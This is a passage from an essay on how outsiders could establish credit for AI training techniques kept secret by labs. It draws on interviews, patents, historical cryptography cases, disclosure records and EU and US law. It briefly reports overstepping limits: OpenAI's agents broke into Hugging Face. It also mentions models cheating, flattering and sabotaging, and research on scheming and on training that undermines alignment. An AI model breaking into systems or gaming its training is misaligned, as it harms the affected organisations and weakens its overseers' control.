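Staff interviews tend to be more useful for a project's history than for its method. A good example is *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, recorded soon after o1 came out by Sequoia Capital, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenAI. The hosts were friendly, and one acknowledged that the researchers could say only so much about how o1 works, then asked what they could share. Akkaya replied that OpenAI uses reinforcement learning to train the models to think, which the company had already announced.

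Lightman said more about the past. He had spent most of his two and a half years at OpenAI trying to make its models better at mathematics, and his team had built several systems specifically for that purpose. A model trained with the new method scored higher than all of them. It also began to identify its mistakes and backtrack, which he had doubted a language model would ever do.

Lightman was also listed first on OpenAI's 2023 paper about judging steps, so an outsider could easily conclude that o1 grew out of that work. He described the new method as beating his team's earlier attempts, which makes this less likely, but he did not say whether it still included a step-by-step reward model. Brown said that AlphaGo's tree search suited Go but failed in games such as poker, and that o1's way of thinking was much more general. This is some evidence against the December roadmap's assumption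 about search, but it does not rule search out.

The value of a talk depends on what the speaker has worked on. Lambert knows firsthand where RLVR came from, and he gave up some credit when he said its key ideas were older. He is a well-informed outsider on o1.

Leaked code names are the least informative of these sources. News reports mentioned an OpenAI project called Q-Star in November 2023, and people immediately tried to deduce its method from the name. The Decoder's *OpenAI's former top researcher says Google caught up because OpenAI stumbled* identifies Q-Star as an early name for the reasoning work that became o1. The name therefore helps date the project to at least ten months before o1's release, but it didn't reveal what OpenAI was doing.

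### Patents and lawsuits

A patent ought to be an excellent source, because the applicant has to name the inventors and describe the invention well enough for a skilled person to reproduce it, and the patent office records the date. One DeepMind patent covers the combination of deep learning and reinforcement learning that the company used to play Atari games. It lists two inventors, Volodymyr Mnih and Koray Kavukcuoglu, while the 2013 paper on the same work lists seven authors, so the patent is the more precise record of credit within the company.

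Patent offices normally publish an application 18 months after the company files it, so a lab that wants to keep a training method secret has a strong reason not to apply. The lab would also struggle to enforce a patent, because it cannot see how its competitors train their models. Patents will therefore tend to cover methods that labs were willing to reveal. A patent also shows only that a company claimed a method, and companies patent many things they never use.

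Trade-secret lawsuits concern the kind of knowledge a company would not patent. In September 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI filed one against OpenAI in a federal court in California, alleging that OpenAI had hired away its employees to obtain secrets, including source code and knowledge of how to build data centres quickly. OpenAI denied this. The public complaint shows which people moved and when, which could help someone trace how a technique might have travelled between the two companies. It does not include details of how xAI trains its models, because a company that discloses its secrets in a public filing loses legal protection for them. Courts usually let the parties file such details under seal.

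### Motive, memory and confidentiality

Almost everyone who could say where a lab's techniques came from stands to gain from the answer. A claim is weaker evidence the more likely the person would be to make it even if it were false. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a lab had a technique before a university published it. If the lab's staff would claim to have been first 90 percent of the time when it was true, and 60 percent of the time when it was not, out of pride or honest confusion, their claim raises the probability only to 60 percent. If they would make a false claim just 10 percent of the time, it raises the probability to 90 percent. A claim with dates and details is stronger evidence because it is riskier to invent.

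Honest people also misremember. The o1 researchers told their story after the project had succeeded, when people naturally recall the moment everything came together. Brown admitted that the path had never been clear and that much of the earlier research had led nowhere. A failed experiment, or a paper someone read in 2022, may have mattered a good deal and still be missing from every account. Dearnaley ran into this problem when he asked Turner about his posts, though neither of them had anything to hide.

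Confidentiality agreements distort staff statements more systematically. An employee can usually praise a published paper, but saying that the lab uses its technique, which would give the inventors credit, would also reveal part of the lab's training method. Staff also tend to stay within what colleagues have already said in public, so matching accounts of o1 from three researchers are not independent evidence.

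Former employees are only partly free of these limits. Jerry Tworek, who worked on o1 from its early days and has since left OpenAI, has publicly criticized the company for putting growth ahead of risky research. He has also said that scaling up reinforcement learning was less powerful than he had expected. He can say these things without revealing a method, but to credit a university team with part of o1, a former colleague would have to reveal what that part was.

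## Cases where secret technical records were later opened

It is hard to check lab staff's claims about the origins of a technique while the records stay private. In three older cases outside AI, records or products eventually let outsiders check who had invented what. In two cases from cryptography, people working in secret had made the inventions before the people who got the credit. In the third, juries found that large companies had used an outsider's windscreen wiper invention.

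### Public-key cryptography at GCHQ

Two people who wanted to exchange coded messages once had to share a secret key first, often by courier. Public-key cryptography removes this step. The receiver publishes a key that anyone can use to encrypt a message and keeps a second, private key to decrypt it. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea in 1976. A year later, Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman described RSA, a practical method for doing this.

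In December 1997 GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, began to release six papers that its staff had written between 1970 and 1987, according to Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers*. They showed that three employees had got there earlier:

| Idea | At GCHQ | In public |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption without a shared secret | James Ellis, 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 |
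| The method now called RSA | Clifford Cocks, 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, 1977 |
| The method now called Diffie–Hellman key exchange | Malcolm Williamson, 1974 | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 |

Schneier (1998) recounts in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* that Ellis took his inspiration from an unknown wartime researcher at Bell Telephone Laboratories, who had suggested that the person receiving a call could add noise to the line. An eavesdropper would hear only noise, but the receiver could subtract it. Ellis realised that if the receiver takes part in the encryption, the sender doesn't need a secret. He had no practical way to do this, and Cocks supplied one.

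In Cocks's method, the receiver chooses two large prime numbers and publishes only their product, *N*. The sender writes the message as a number *C*, smaller than *N*, and sends

$$D = C^N \bmod N$$

where "mod *N*" means the remainder after dividing by *N*. Suppose the primes are 3 and 11, so *N* is 33, and the message is 2. Dividing 2³³ by 33 leaves a remainder of 8, which the sender transmits. The receiver raises 8 to the seventh power, divides by 33 again and gets back 2. Working out that the right power is 7 requires the two primes. Anyone can find the factors of 33, but there is no publicly known practical way to do it when the primes are hundreds of digits long. RSA works the same way, except that the receiver can choose the sender's exponent instead of always using *N*. Cocks had therefore invented a special case of RSA.

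Cryptographers had some reason to be cautious about the announcement, because GCHQ was claiming priority two decades late and the copies that circulated for years afterwards were retyped. Gutmann (1997), in *UK spooks invent RSA, DH in 1973*, passed the news to a mailing list and wrote only that GCHQ's paper "claims" priority. In 2016 GCHQ released Ellis's original 1970 papers, as The Aperiodical's *GCHQ has declassified James Ellis's papers on public key cryptography* reported. Scans of the originals differed from the retyped versions only in formatting and small typing errors. Diffie, who had more to lose from the claim than almost anyone, had by then accepted that GCHQ's staff had invented the technique in parallel.

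The disclosure changed who was known to be first but had much less effect on who gets the credit. The methods still carry the names of the people who published them, and Diffie received the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, 18 years after GCHQ's announcement. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast* includes a nomination that credits him with creating "an entire new field of scientific inquiry", and then acknowledges the earlier work at GCHQ. Crediting the people who published seems reasonable, because the companies that built the first secure internet products could only use what was public.

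GCHQ may also have worked out less than the public inventors did. Diffie and Hellman had proposed digital signatures, which let a recipient check who sent a message. In December 1977, Ellis wrote that many people feared spoofing would make GCHQ's method unusable. This suggests that the agency still lacked a good answer to a problem academics had been discussing in print for a year.

The secrecy was hardest on the employees. In *Unsung Heroes of Cryptography*, Singh describes interviewing two GCHQ cryptographers who had only just been allowed to discuss work from 25 years earlier. Ellis died in November 1997, a few days before the release.

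### The hidden design of DES

IBM developed the Data Encryption Standard (DES) around 1974, after a bank asked for a way to protect messages between its cash machines and its computer. The US government adopted it as a national standard in 1977 and published the whole algorithm, but not the reasons for its design. Outside cryptographers were in much the same position as researchers today who can download a model's weights but aren't told how it was trained.

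DES scrambles a message in 16 rounds. In each round, it combines part of the message with part of the secret key and passes the result through eight lookup tables, known as S-boxes. The combining operation, written ⊕, gives 0 when two bits match and 1 when they differ. Differential cryptanalysis exploits a weakness in this arrangement. The attacker has two messages, *a* and *b*, encrypted with the same key *k*, and looks at the difference between them:

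$$(a \oplus k) \oplus (b \oplus k) = a \oplus b$$

The key cancels out, so the attacker knows the difference going into an S-box without knowing the key. Some output differences are much more likely than others. In one example, 8 of the 32 input pairs with a given difference produce the same output difference, whereas an even spread would give 2. By following the most likely differences through the rounds for an enormous number of messages, the attacker can work out the key.

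In 1990, Biham and Shamir's *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems* presented differential cryptanalysis as a new type of attack. It broke an eight-round version of DES in a few minutes on a personal computer, but was much less effective against the full version.

Coppersmith (1994), in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, explained why. Don Coppersmith had helped design DES, and he disclosed that IBM's team had known about the attack by 1974. They called it the "T attack" and chose the S-boxes to resist it. One of their rules was that no more than 8 of the 32 pairs could share an output difference, so an attacker's prediction for any one S-box is right at most a quarter of the time. Other rules forced the differences to spread through at least 1.6 S-boxes per round on average. An attacker has to follow them for about 12 rounds, or roughly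 19 S-boxes. If the S-boxes behave independently, the chance that every prediction is right is at most

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^{19} \approx \frac{1}{275\text{ billion}}$$

Biham and Shamir later estimated that to attack full DES, an attacker would need to choose about 160 trillion messages and have them encrypted by a machine that held the secret key.

IBM kept the attack secret after discussions with the National Security Agency (NSA), the American counterpart of GCHQ. The attack worked against many ciphers, and publishing it would have weakened America's lead in cryptography. Outsiders noticed IBM's silence, and many suspected that DES had a hidden weakness, although IBM had actually designed it to resist the attack.

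Coppersmith was describing his own team's work twenty years later, and he admitted to having strong opinions about it. But the S-boxes had been public since the 1970s, and once outsiders knew about the attack, they could test the S-boxes and see that they resisted it far better than random tables would have. Outsiders had also worked out several of the design rules by reverse engineering. These findings are better evidence than anyone's memory, because IBM could not have changed the published tables afterwards to fit his account.

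It is still unclear who deserves credit for the attack. Coppersmith credits the IBM team as a whole with knowing about it. The NSA's concern suggests that it may have known too, so IBM may not have been first. Coppersmith also notes that, in public research, Bert den Boer had used some of the ideas in 1988 and Sean Murphy published the method in 1990, shortly before several of Biham and Shamir's papers. Biham and Shamir had been working on it since 1988.

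The disclosure also covered only one attack. According to Schneier's *Applied Cryptography, Second Edition*, Shamir challenged Coppersmith to say that he had found no stronger attack on DES since then, and Coppersmith did not answer.

### Robert Kearns's wiper

In 1963, Robert Kearns, an engineering professor in Detroit, built an electronic intermittent windscreen wiper, which paused between wipes. A capacitor stored charge until its voltage reached a certain level, then discharged and ran the motor for one wipe. According to Invention & Technology's *The Windshield Wiper*, Kearns took a prototype to Ford in a sealed box and refused to explain it. An executive told him that the law required him to disclose how it worked because wipers were a safety feature. Kearns did so, and some months later Ford told him it would use its own electronic system.

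Ford began selling intermittent wipers in 1969. Kearns found his design in a commercial wiper control in 1976, though accounts differ on which company made it. Scientific American's *Intermittent Windshield Wipers* suggests it was Ford. According to Hackaday's *The Back And Forth Of Windshield Wipers And Patent Lawsuits* (2020), the control came from a Mercedes, and Kearns then went through the patent filings of Ford and other carmakers. If Hackaday is right, opening the control gave Kearns a reason to suspect Ford but did not show what Ford had done.

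Kearns sued Ford in 1978 and Chrysler in 1982. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit's *Kearns v. Chrysler Corp* (1994) describes the results. In January 1990 a jury found that Ford had failed to prove his patents invalid, and the court entered judgment that Ford had infringed four of them. Ford eventually paid $10.2 million. A second jury found that Chrysler had infringed three and set a royalty of 90 cents for each of about 12.6 million wiper units, or $11.3 million in total. Interest and costs raised that to $18.7 million.

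The verdicts established that both companies had used what Kearns had patented, but a company can infringe a patent without copying anyone, because independent invention is no defence. Both juries found that the infringement was not wilful. Kearns had given Ford the opportunity to copy him. *Jury Finds Ford Violated Windshield Wiper Patent* (Los Angeles Times, 1990) reported that his lawsuit alleged he had made "numerous disclosures" of confidential designs to Ford's engineers. But the verdict does not settle whether they took the design from him, worked it out themselves or did some of each.

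Ford has always disputed how much Kearns contributed. *Flash of Genius*, Ford's statement about the 2008 film of Kearns's life, credited "hundreds of engineers" at many firms and described the wiper as an evolution of existing parts. Ford's account has some merit, because a Ford engineer had built an intermittent wiper in the late 1950s. It used a metal coil that expanded as it warmed up, but it worked badly and failed completely in the cold. Kearns replied that his combination of parts was new, and the jury in the Ford case upheld his patents.

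Only the Ford jury considered whether the patents were valid, because Chrysler had agreed beforehand to accept the outcome of that case on the question. When Chrysler tried to introduce evidence of earlier wipers, the judge called this a "back door" attack on the patents, according to the Los Angeles Times (1995). The two verdicts are therefore not independent evidence that the invention was original.

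Kearns cared about credit more than money. DBusiness' *Side Swipe* reports that he turned down $30 million from Ford during the first case, and said that if he left with only a cheque he would be "nothing more than an employee of Ford". He had wanted $50 for every Ford car with the wipers, over 50 times the royalty the Chrysler jury later set. Even when an outsider can prove that a company used an invention, people may still disagree about how much it was worth.

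### What made proof possible

To win, Kearns needed patents that dated his invention and described it precisely, so that a jury could compare it with the carmakers' circuits. He also needed the circuits to be on sale, so that anyone could buy one and take it apart, and courts that could compel companies to hand over documents and their staff to testify under oath. Even then, the Ford case took 12 years to reach trial, and the patents had long expired by the time the Supreme Court let the Chrysler award stand in 1995. His remaining lawsuits failed after he began to miss deadlines, so no court decided whether the other carmakers had used his design.

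In the cryptography cases, both organisations chose to release evidence that made them look good. GCHQ's dated papers settled the order of invention, and the published S-boxes largely did the same for DES. An agency that had been beaten by a university would have had little reason to declassify its failed attempts.

These cases show that secrecy can hide either an earlier invention or the use of someone else's, though three famous cases can't show how often each happens. They also show that people who publish an idea can keep most of the credit for making it available, even after it turns out that someone else had it first.

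The same kinds of proof would be much harder to obtain for AI training. Kearns could point to one circuit, but a lab combines dozens of techniques, many of them small changes to data or settings that nobody would think to patent. Someone could also open a wiper control to see how it worked, and the DES tables contained visible signs of what their designers knew. Researchers can't work out a language model's training from its weights in this way, and the closed labs don't release the weights.

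Staff moving between AI companies also makes it harder to tell whether two labs found a method independently. It is easy to believe that Diffie and Hellman worked independently of GCHQ, because its employees could not talk about their work or take it to another employer. When two AI labs use the same method, one may have hired somebody who learned it at the other.

Labs presumably have dated code and experiment logs that could settle many questions about who developed a technique first, and proposals for disclosure could use them. But a researcher who published a technique without patenting it has no obvious way to get a court to demand those records.

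## What disclosure would settle the question

An outside inventor cannot force a lab to open its experiment logs, so the lab would have to show them voluntarily or because a law required it. But it would not need to publish its whole recipe. Credit for a technique depends on four questions, and a separate record could answer each one:

| Question | Record that would answer it |
|---|---|
| Did the lab use the technique? | A list of techniques for each model |
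| Where did the technique come from? | A provenance note, backed by dated internal documents |
| Did the lab choose it over others? | A list of techniques the lab tried and rejected |
| Did it matter? | An ablation near the scale of the real training run |

### Use and origin

A list of techniques has to be specific enough to identify an inventor. "We use RLHF" could describe what OpenAI did in 2022 or what Apple did in 2024. "DPO on pairs of answers that the model wrote itself, after supervised fine-tuning" identifies the algorithm, the stage and the kind of data. A lab that published this would help rivals somewhat but keep the data itself secret, and Lambert considers the data more important than the algorithm.

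The provenance note should state who at the lab proposed the technique and when, which papers they had read, and whether the lab had funded or employed anyone who wrote those papers. A lab may write a flattering account, but dated documents make this harder, particularly ones that staff wrote before they knew the technique would work. If an engineer's original proposal links to a university's paper, the lab can hardly claim later that it had the idea independently. A proposal without a link proves much less, because the engineer may have heard about the idea in conversation.

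Labs could also release only the documents that make them look good, as GCHQ was free to do. To prevent this, staff could write a note for every technique when they add it to a training run, before anyone knows which techniques will become famous. An outside reviewer could then check a random sample of the notes against the code and experiment logs. If a lab has 20 notes and 4 are false, a reviewer who checks 5 has a 72 percent chance of picking at least one false note.

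### Why rejected techniques belong in the record

Readers would need a list of the techniques a lab has rejected as well as a list of those it uses. A lab that keeps some techniques secret can't truthfully say that its list of techniques in use is complete, so readers can't assume that the lab doesn't use a technique just because it is missing from that list.

In the earlier invented example, observers wrongly presumed that a lab used three published techniques. They could not correct this from the lab's own list, because the three might have been among the 14 techniques it kept secret. If the lab also states that it tried those three and dropped them, the apparent outside share falls from 78 percent back to 67, and rivals learn hardly anything about the 14 secret techniques. DeepSeek made this kind of disclosure when it reported what had not worked for R1.

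A lab's rejection of a technique is informative only if readers know how hard the lab tried to make it work. PPO looked harmful for programming until Xu and colleagues tuned it, so a lab that tests a method for two days on a small model has learned little about whether the method works. The record should give the size of the model and the rough length of the trial. It should also separate techniques the lab rejected from those it never tried, because only a trial can provide evidence against a technique.

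Labs will object, correctly, that disclosing their failures would let rivals skip those experiments. A lab could avoid giving away most of this information by saying only whether it uses the published techniques that people widely believe it uses. It would have to answer for all of them, because if it denied using four out of five and declined to comment on the fifth, people would guess that it uses the fifth.

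### The cost of measuring what mattered

An ablation is by far the most expensive record. Suppose a full post-training run costs $10 million and combines 20 techniques (both numbers are invented). Leaving out each technique in turn takes 21 runs, including one with the full recipe, and costs $210 million. If each run used a tenth of the computing power, the total would fall to about $21 million. The results would still understate the effects of techniques that overlap, and testing every combination would take far too many runs.

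A lab could get a useful answer much more cheaply by sorting its techniques into two groups, its own and other people's. It would need only four runs: one with both groups, one with each group alone, and one with neither. These would cost $4 million at a tenth of full scale, and the lab could then use the Shapley value to divide the improvement between insiders and outsiders.

This design has its own problems. A model without supervised fine-tuning may not work as an assistant, so the lab would have to replace basic techniques with simple substitutes instead of removing them. The provenance notes also need to be accurate, because putting a technique in the wrong group would spoil the comparison. And a tenth of full scale may be too small, since some of the changes that Khatri and colleagues tested helped only in longer runs. A careful lab would run the comparison at two scales and report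 whether the gap grew or shrank.

Labs could also publish the ablations they already run while developing a model. This would take almost no extra work, but engineers mostly test changes they are unsure about, so the results would provide little evidence about techniques that everyone assumes work.

### A record for inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting is a good test case because its inventors published early and credited one another. The record below is for Anthropic and uses only what was public at the end of October 2025, the month the technique got its name.

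| Entry | What the public knew | Blank |
|---|---|---|
| Use in Claude | Nothing in Anthropic's post on the technique | Which models, if any, at which stage and with which prompts |
| First publication | Two papers on the same day in October 2025, with a close relative in a February control condition | None |
| Inventors | One group with no Anthropic employees, and another in which 9 of the 11 authors were not employees | Who at Anthropic suggested the fellows' project, and when |
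| Earlier use inside Anthropic | Nothing | Any dated experiment from before the fellows' project |
| Alternatives | Other prompts, tested on small open models | Whether Anthropic tried preventative steering or better data filtering on Claude, and with what result |
| Contribution | Less cheating and flattery in small models, and less misalignment in GPT-4.1 | Any effect on Claude, alone or combined with other training |

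The public could fill in most of the entries about the invention but almost none about Claude. If Anthropic announced that it trains Claude with inoculation prompting, that would fill only part of the first row.

A lab could fill all the blanks in a short paragraph. In an invented example, a lab writes that it used the technique in reinforcement learning on coding tasks for one model. An engineer proposed it in November and cited both papers. The lab had tried preventative steering on a small model for two weeks and dropped it because the model got worse at coding. In a run at a tenth of full scale, leaving out the prompts raised the rate of sabotage from 2 to 5 percent. A rival would learn that the technique is worth trying, but would still have to do the hard part of finding prompts that work.

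### Four ways to disclose a record

A lab can publish such a record immediately, publish it later, show it to reviewers in confidence, or publish only a code that establishes its date.

| Channel | Who learns what | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate publication | Everyone learns what the lab chooses to write | Whether the account is accurate and complete |
| Delayed publication | Everyone learns the same things later | Who deserves credit in the meantime |
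| Confidential review with a public summary | Reviewers see the records, and the public learns their conclusions | Whatever the reviewers did not examine or may not publish |
| Cryptographic commitment | The public learns at first only that some document exists, and can read and date it once the lab reveals it | Whether the lab used the technique, where the idea came from and how much it helped |

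Immediate publication is best for outside inventors, who can dispute the lab's account while people still remember what happened. Labs may object that publication would help people misuse their models, which is a good reason to withhold the examples that teach a model to resist jailbreaks, since an attacker could study them for gaps. Techniques that make models more capable, such as RLVR, are also riskier to describe than ones that only make them refuse. But an attacker can do very little with the name of an inventor or the date of a proposal.

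Delaying disclosure weakens the commercial objection to it, because a lead in AI doesn't last long. Anthropic was willing to explain its training on constitutional documents after about six months. A delay of 18 months, as with patent applications, would probably protect most of a technique's commercial value. The wait is harder on inventors, since a doctoral student may have left research by the time a lab confirms it used her method. The lab may also change its mind about publishing, so it should deposit the record with a third party at the start.

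A cryptographic commitment lets a lab prove later that it had a document by a certain date, without showing it to anyone now. The lab takes the document *m*, puts a long random number *r* in front of it, and runs the result through a hash function *H*, a public procedure that turns any file into a short fingerprint:

$$c = H(r \,\|\, m)$$

The symbol ‖ means that *m* follows *r*. The lab first publishes only *c*, in a newspaper or anywhere else that fixes the date. When it later publishes *m* and *r*, anyone can repeat the calculation, and the fingerprints will match only if the lab has not changed a single character. Without the random number, a rival could hash a few thousand likely sentences, such as "We use DPO", and see whether one matched.

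Scientists once used anagrams to establish priority without revealing their discoveries. Robert Hooke published his law of springs as a jumble of letters in 1676 and revealed the solution two years later. By publishing a cryptographic commitment, OpenAI could have proved when it had the main ideas behind o1 without giving them to DeepSeek.

But a commitment proves only that a document existed. The lab's staff might have taken the idea from someone else's unpublished draft, or never used it. A lab could also commit to many ideas and reveal only the ones that turned out well. If it commits to 500 one-line ideas a year, and each has a 2 percent chance of matching something that outsiders later publish, it can claim to have invented about ten things first each year without having developed any of them. Committing to experimental results would make this much harder, as would a promise to open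 every commitment after a fixed number of years.

### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act already requires developers of "general-purpose AI models", which include the models behind ChatGPT and Claude, to write some of this down. The European Commission's *Article 53* page gives the law as it stood on 27 July 2026. A developer must keep technical documentation of its model, including the training process, and provide it on request to national authorities and the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator. The documentation must contain at least the information listed in the Act's Annex XI.

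Annex XI requires developers to document the design specifications of the training process, "including training methodologies and techniques", the key design choices, with the rationale and assumptions behind them, and what they designed the model to optimise for. For the most powerful models, which the Act classifies as posing systemic risk, the developer must also describe in detail, where applicable, how it adapted the model, including by alignment and fine-tuning.

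On paper, this goes a long way towards a list of techniques. In practice, most developers are likely to look to the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary code they can follow to show that they comply. Rishi Bommasani, who was vice-chair of the working group for its transparency chapter, also helps run the Transparency Index. The chapter comes with a *Model Documentation Form*, and four of its entries bear on post-training:

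| Entry | Recommended length | Who may see it |
|---|---|---|
| Training process: main stages, techniques and key design choices | 400 words | AI Office and national authorities, on request |
| Decision rationale: how and why the developer made the key choices | 200 words | AI Office and national authorities, on request |
| How the developer obtained its data, including human labels and machine-written data | 300 words | AI Office and national authorities, on request |
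| How the developer processed its data | 300 words | The same authorities, and companies that build on the model |

None of these answers goes to the public. Article 53 requires developers to publish a summary of the content used for training, but not a description of their training methods.

A developer could name every important technique in 400 words. But the sample answer on the form describes a model "post-trained on a dataset of human preferences for 10 epochs", or ten passes through the data. A regulator could not tell from this whether the developer had used RLHF or DPO, let alone which version. Developers may mention rejected alternatives when they explain their choices, but the form doesn't require them to list any. It also has no entry for who invented a technique or how much the technique contributed.

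The authorities can ask developers for more information than the form contains, but only for their work under the Act, which does not include deciding who deserves credit. According to the form, each request must state its legal basis and purpose and cover only what is strictly necessary for the authorities' work.

Officials who see the answers must also keep them confidential. Article 78, reproduced in *Article 78 Confidentiality* by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires everyone involved in applying the Act to protect trade secrets and source code. The exceptions come from another EU law and cover cases such as journalism and exposing wrongdoing, but using a published technique without saying so would rarely count as wrongdoing.

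Margoni and King (2026), in *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act*, explain that these rules follow the principle of giving more sensitive information to fewer people. That may be sensible for safety, but it makes credit harder to assign, because a technique's inventors, who are best able to recognise it, never see the descriptions. The Code has not made up for this by encouraging companies to publish more about training. Wan and colleagues found that its signatories scored slightly higher than other companies on the 2025 Transparency Index, but mostly because they disclosed more about matters such as usage policies.

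The form may be most useful to historians. According to *General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a guide from the law firm AKD, developers must update the form when a model changes and keep the old versions for ten years after the model goes on the market. If a court or a later law opens these files, the dated versions could show when a company first reported using a technique.

### California and New York

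American law requires even less disclosure of training methods. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, including those used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A developer therefore has to count the calculations used in post-training but doesn't have to describe the methods. The largest developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. When they release a model, they must also summarise their risk assessments and say how far they involved outside evaluators. They may describe a safety technique in these documents, but the law doesn't require them to say which techniques they used in training or who invented them.

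They may also redact trade secrets, but they must then describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the full version for five years. That rule would work well for a credit record, because readers would at least know where something was missing.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. State lawmakers amended it to follow California's approach, and it also covers safety plans, risk assessments and reports of serious incidents. A university team would not learn from the disclosures required under either law whether a lab had used its technique.

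### Evaluators inside the labs

In autumn 2026 the labs began to allow much closer confidential review. OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face that July. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that outside evaluators should work inside AI companies and be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed a few days later that they should have "editorial independence".

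Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (13 October 2026) reported that both companies had sought strict control over what evaluators could publish and were still doing so on 5 October, according to two people familiar with the talks. The companies worried that the findings would reveal trade secrets or that evaluators would take what they learned to rivals. Measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at two labs at once. One person said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had moved on by 8 October.

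Anthropic told Reuters that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve new evaluators' reports. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said that its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. These replies narrow the accusation more than they refute it, because both companies kept some way of removing trade secrets, which include training techniques.

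OpenAI redacted nonpublic information from a report by two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. The nonprofits stood by their findings and said that the report had lost nothing else important to its conclusions because of OpenAI's feedback. But they also said that the risk of deterring companies from inviting evaluators had influenced how they wrote and redacted it. Reviewers looking into credit for alignment techniques would feel this pressure even more, because a lab has much less reason to invite them.

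Two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access" and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic also gave training information as an example of what it considers too commercially sensitive to publish. METR may therefore learn a good deal about how Anthropic trains Claude that its published assessments leave out.

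OpenAI followed on 16 November with its own arrangements, announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the assessment, they may see material including source code, training data and intermediate versions of models, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the tests OpenAI uses to check alignment after post-training.

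Apollo Research's work comes closest to what a credit review would need. Six Apollo staff will spend four months at OpenAI, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). One of their questions is whether training gives models an incentive to undermine their own alignment. To study this, they will see records of OpenAI's training interventions, according to the announcement as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). These records could also show which techniques OpenAI used, but none of Apollo's questions is about who invented them.

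The terms also limit what Apollo can publish. OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may use what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

Several researchers found the access too narrow. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and none could read OpenAI's internal messages. A reviewer would expect to find an engineer recommending a university's paper in those messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments, that it expects to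 deepen these relationships, and that evaluators can ask to speak to employees it has not already approved. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that METR's alignment assessment is narrower than the one METR had proposed. Mowshowitz welcomed the programme but concluded that it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

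Apollo's rule on attestation could settle some credit questions while taking little time away from safety work. An evaluator who already has access could ask OpenAI to attest to whether it used a particular published technique in a particular model, and could report a refusal.

Questions about where a technique originated would be harder to settle. A reviewer sometimes has to compare dates at two labs, which would be difficult if evaluators could not work at both. Evaluators may also have a stake in the answer. Apollo has worked with OpenAI on testing its training against scheming, and a Redwood researcher co-wrote one of the two papers on inoculation prompting. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. A review of credit would also have to exclude people who invented or helped develop the techniques.

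### OpenAI's pretraining figures

Labs can disclose commercially sensitive information when they think the reason is good enough. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist published years of internal measurements in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). He acknowledged that they would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but thought the need for shared safety measures outweighed this.

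The measurements concern pretraining. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. On OpenAI's main test set, the logarithm of perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. The newspaper's summary mentions fine-tuning and reinforcement learning only as ways of bringing out what a pretrained model can do, and gives no details of how OpenAI uses them.

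The perplexity figures still give outsiders a rough idea of how much post-training matters. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz points out that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier. He concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning. That may be too strong, because OpenAI changed its tokenizer during those years and admits that its test set is small. If he is roughly right, the inventors of OpenAI's post-training techniques deserve much of the credit for that progress, but the figures don't identify them.
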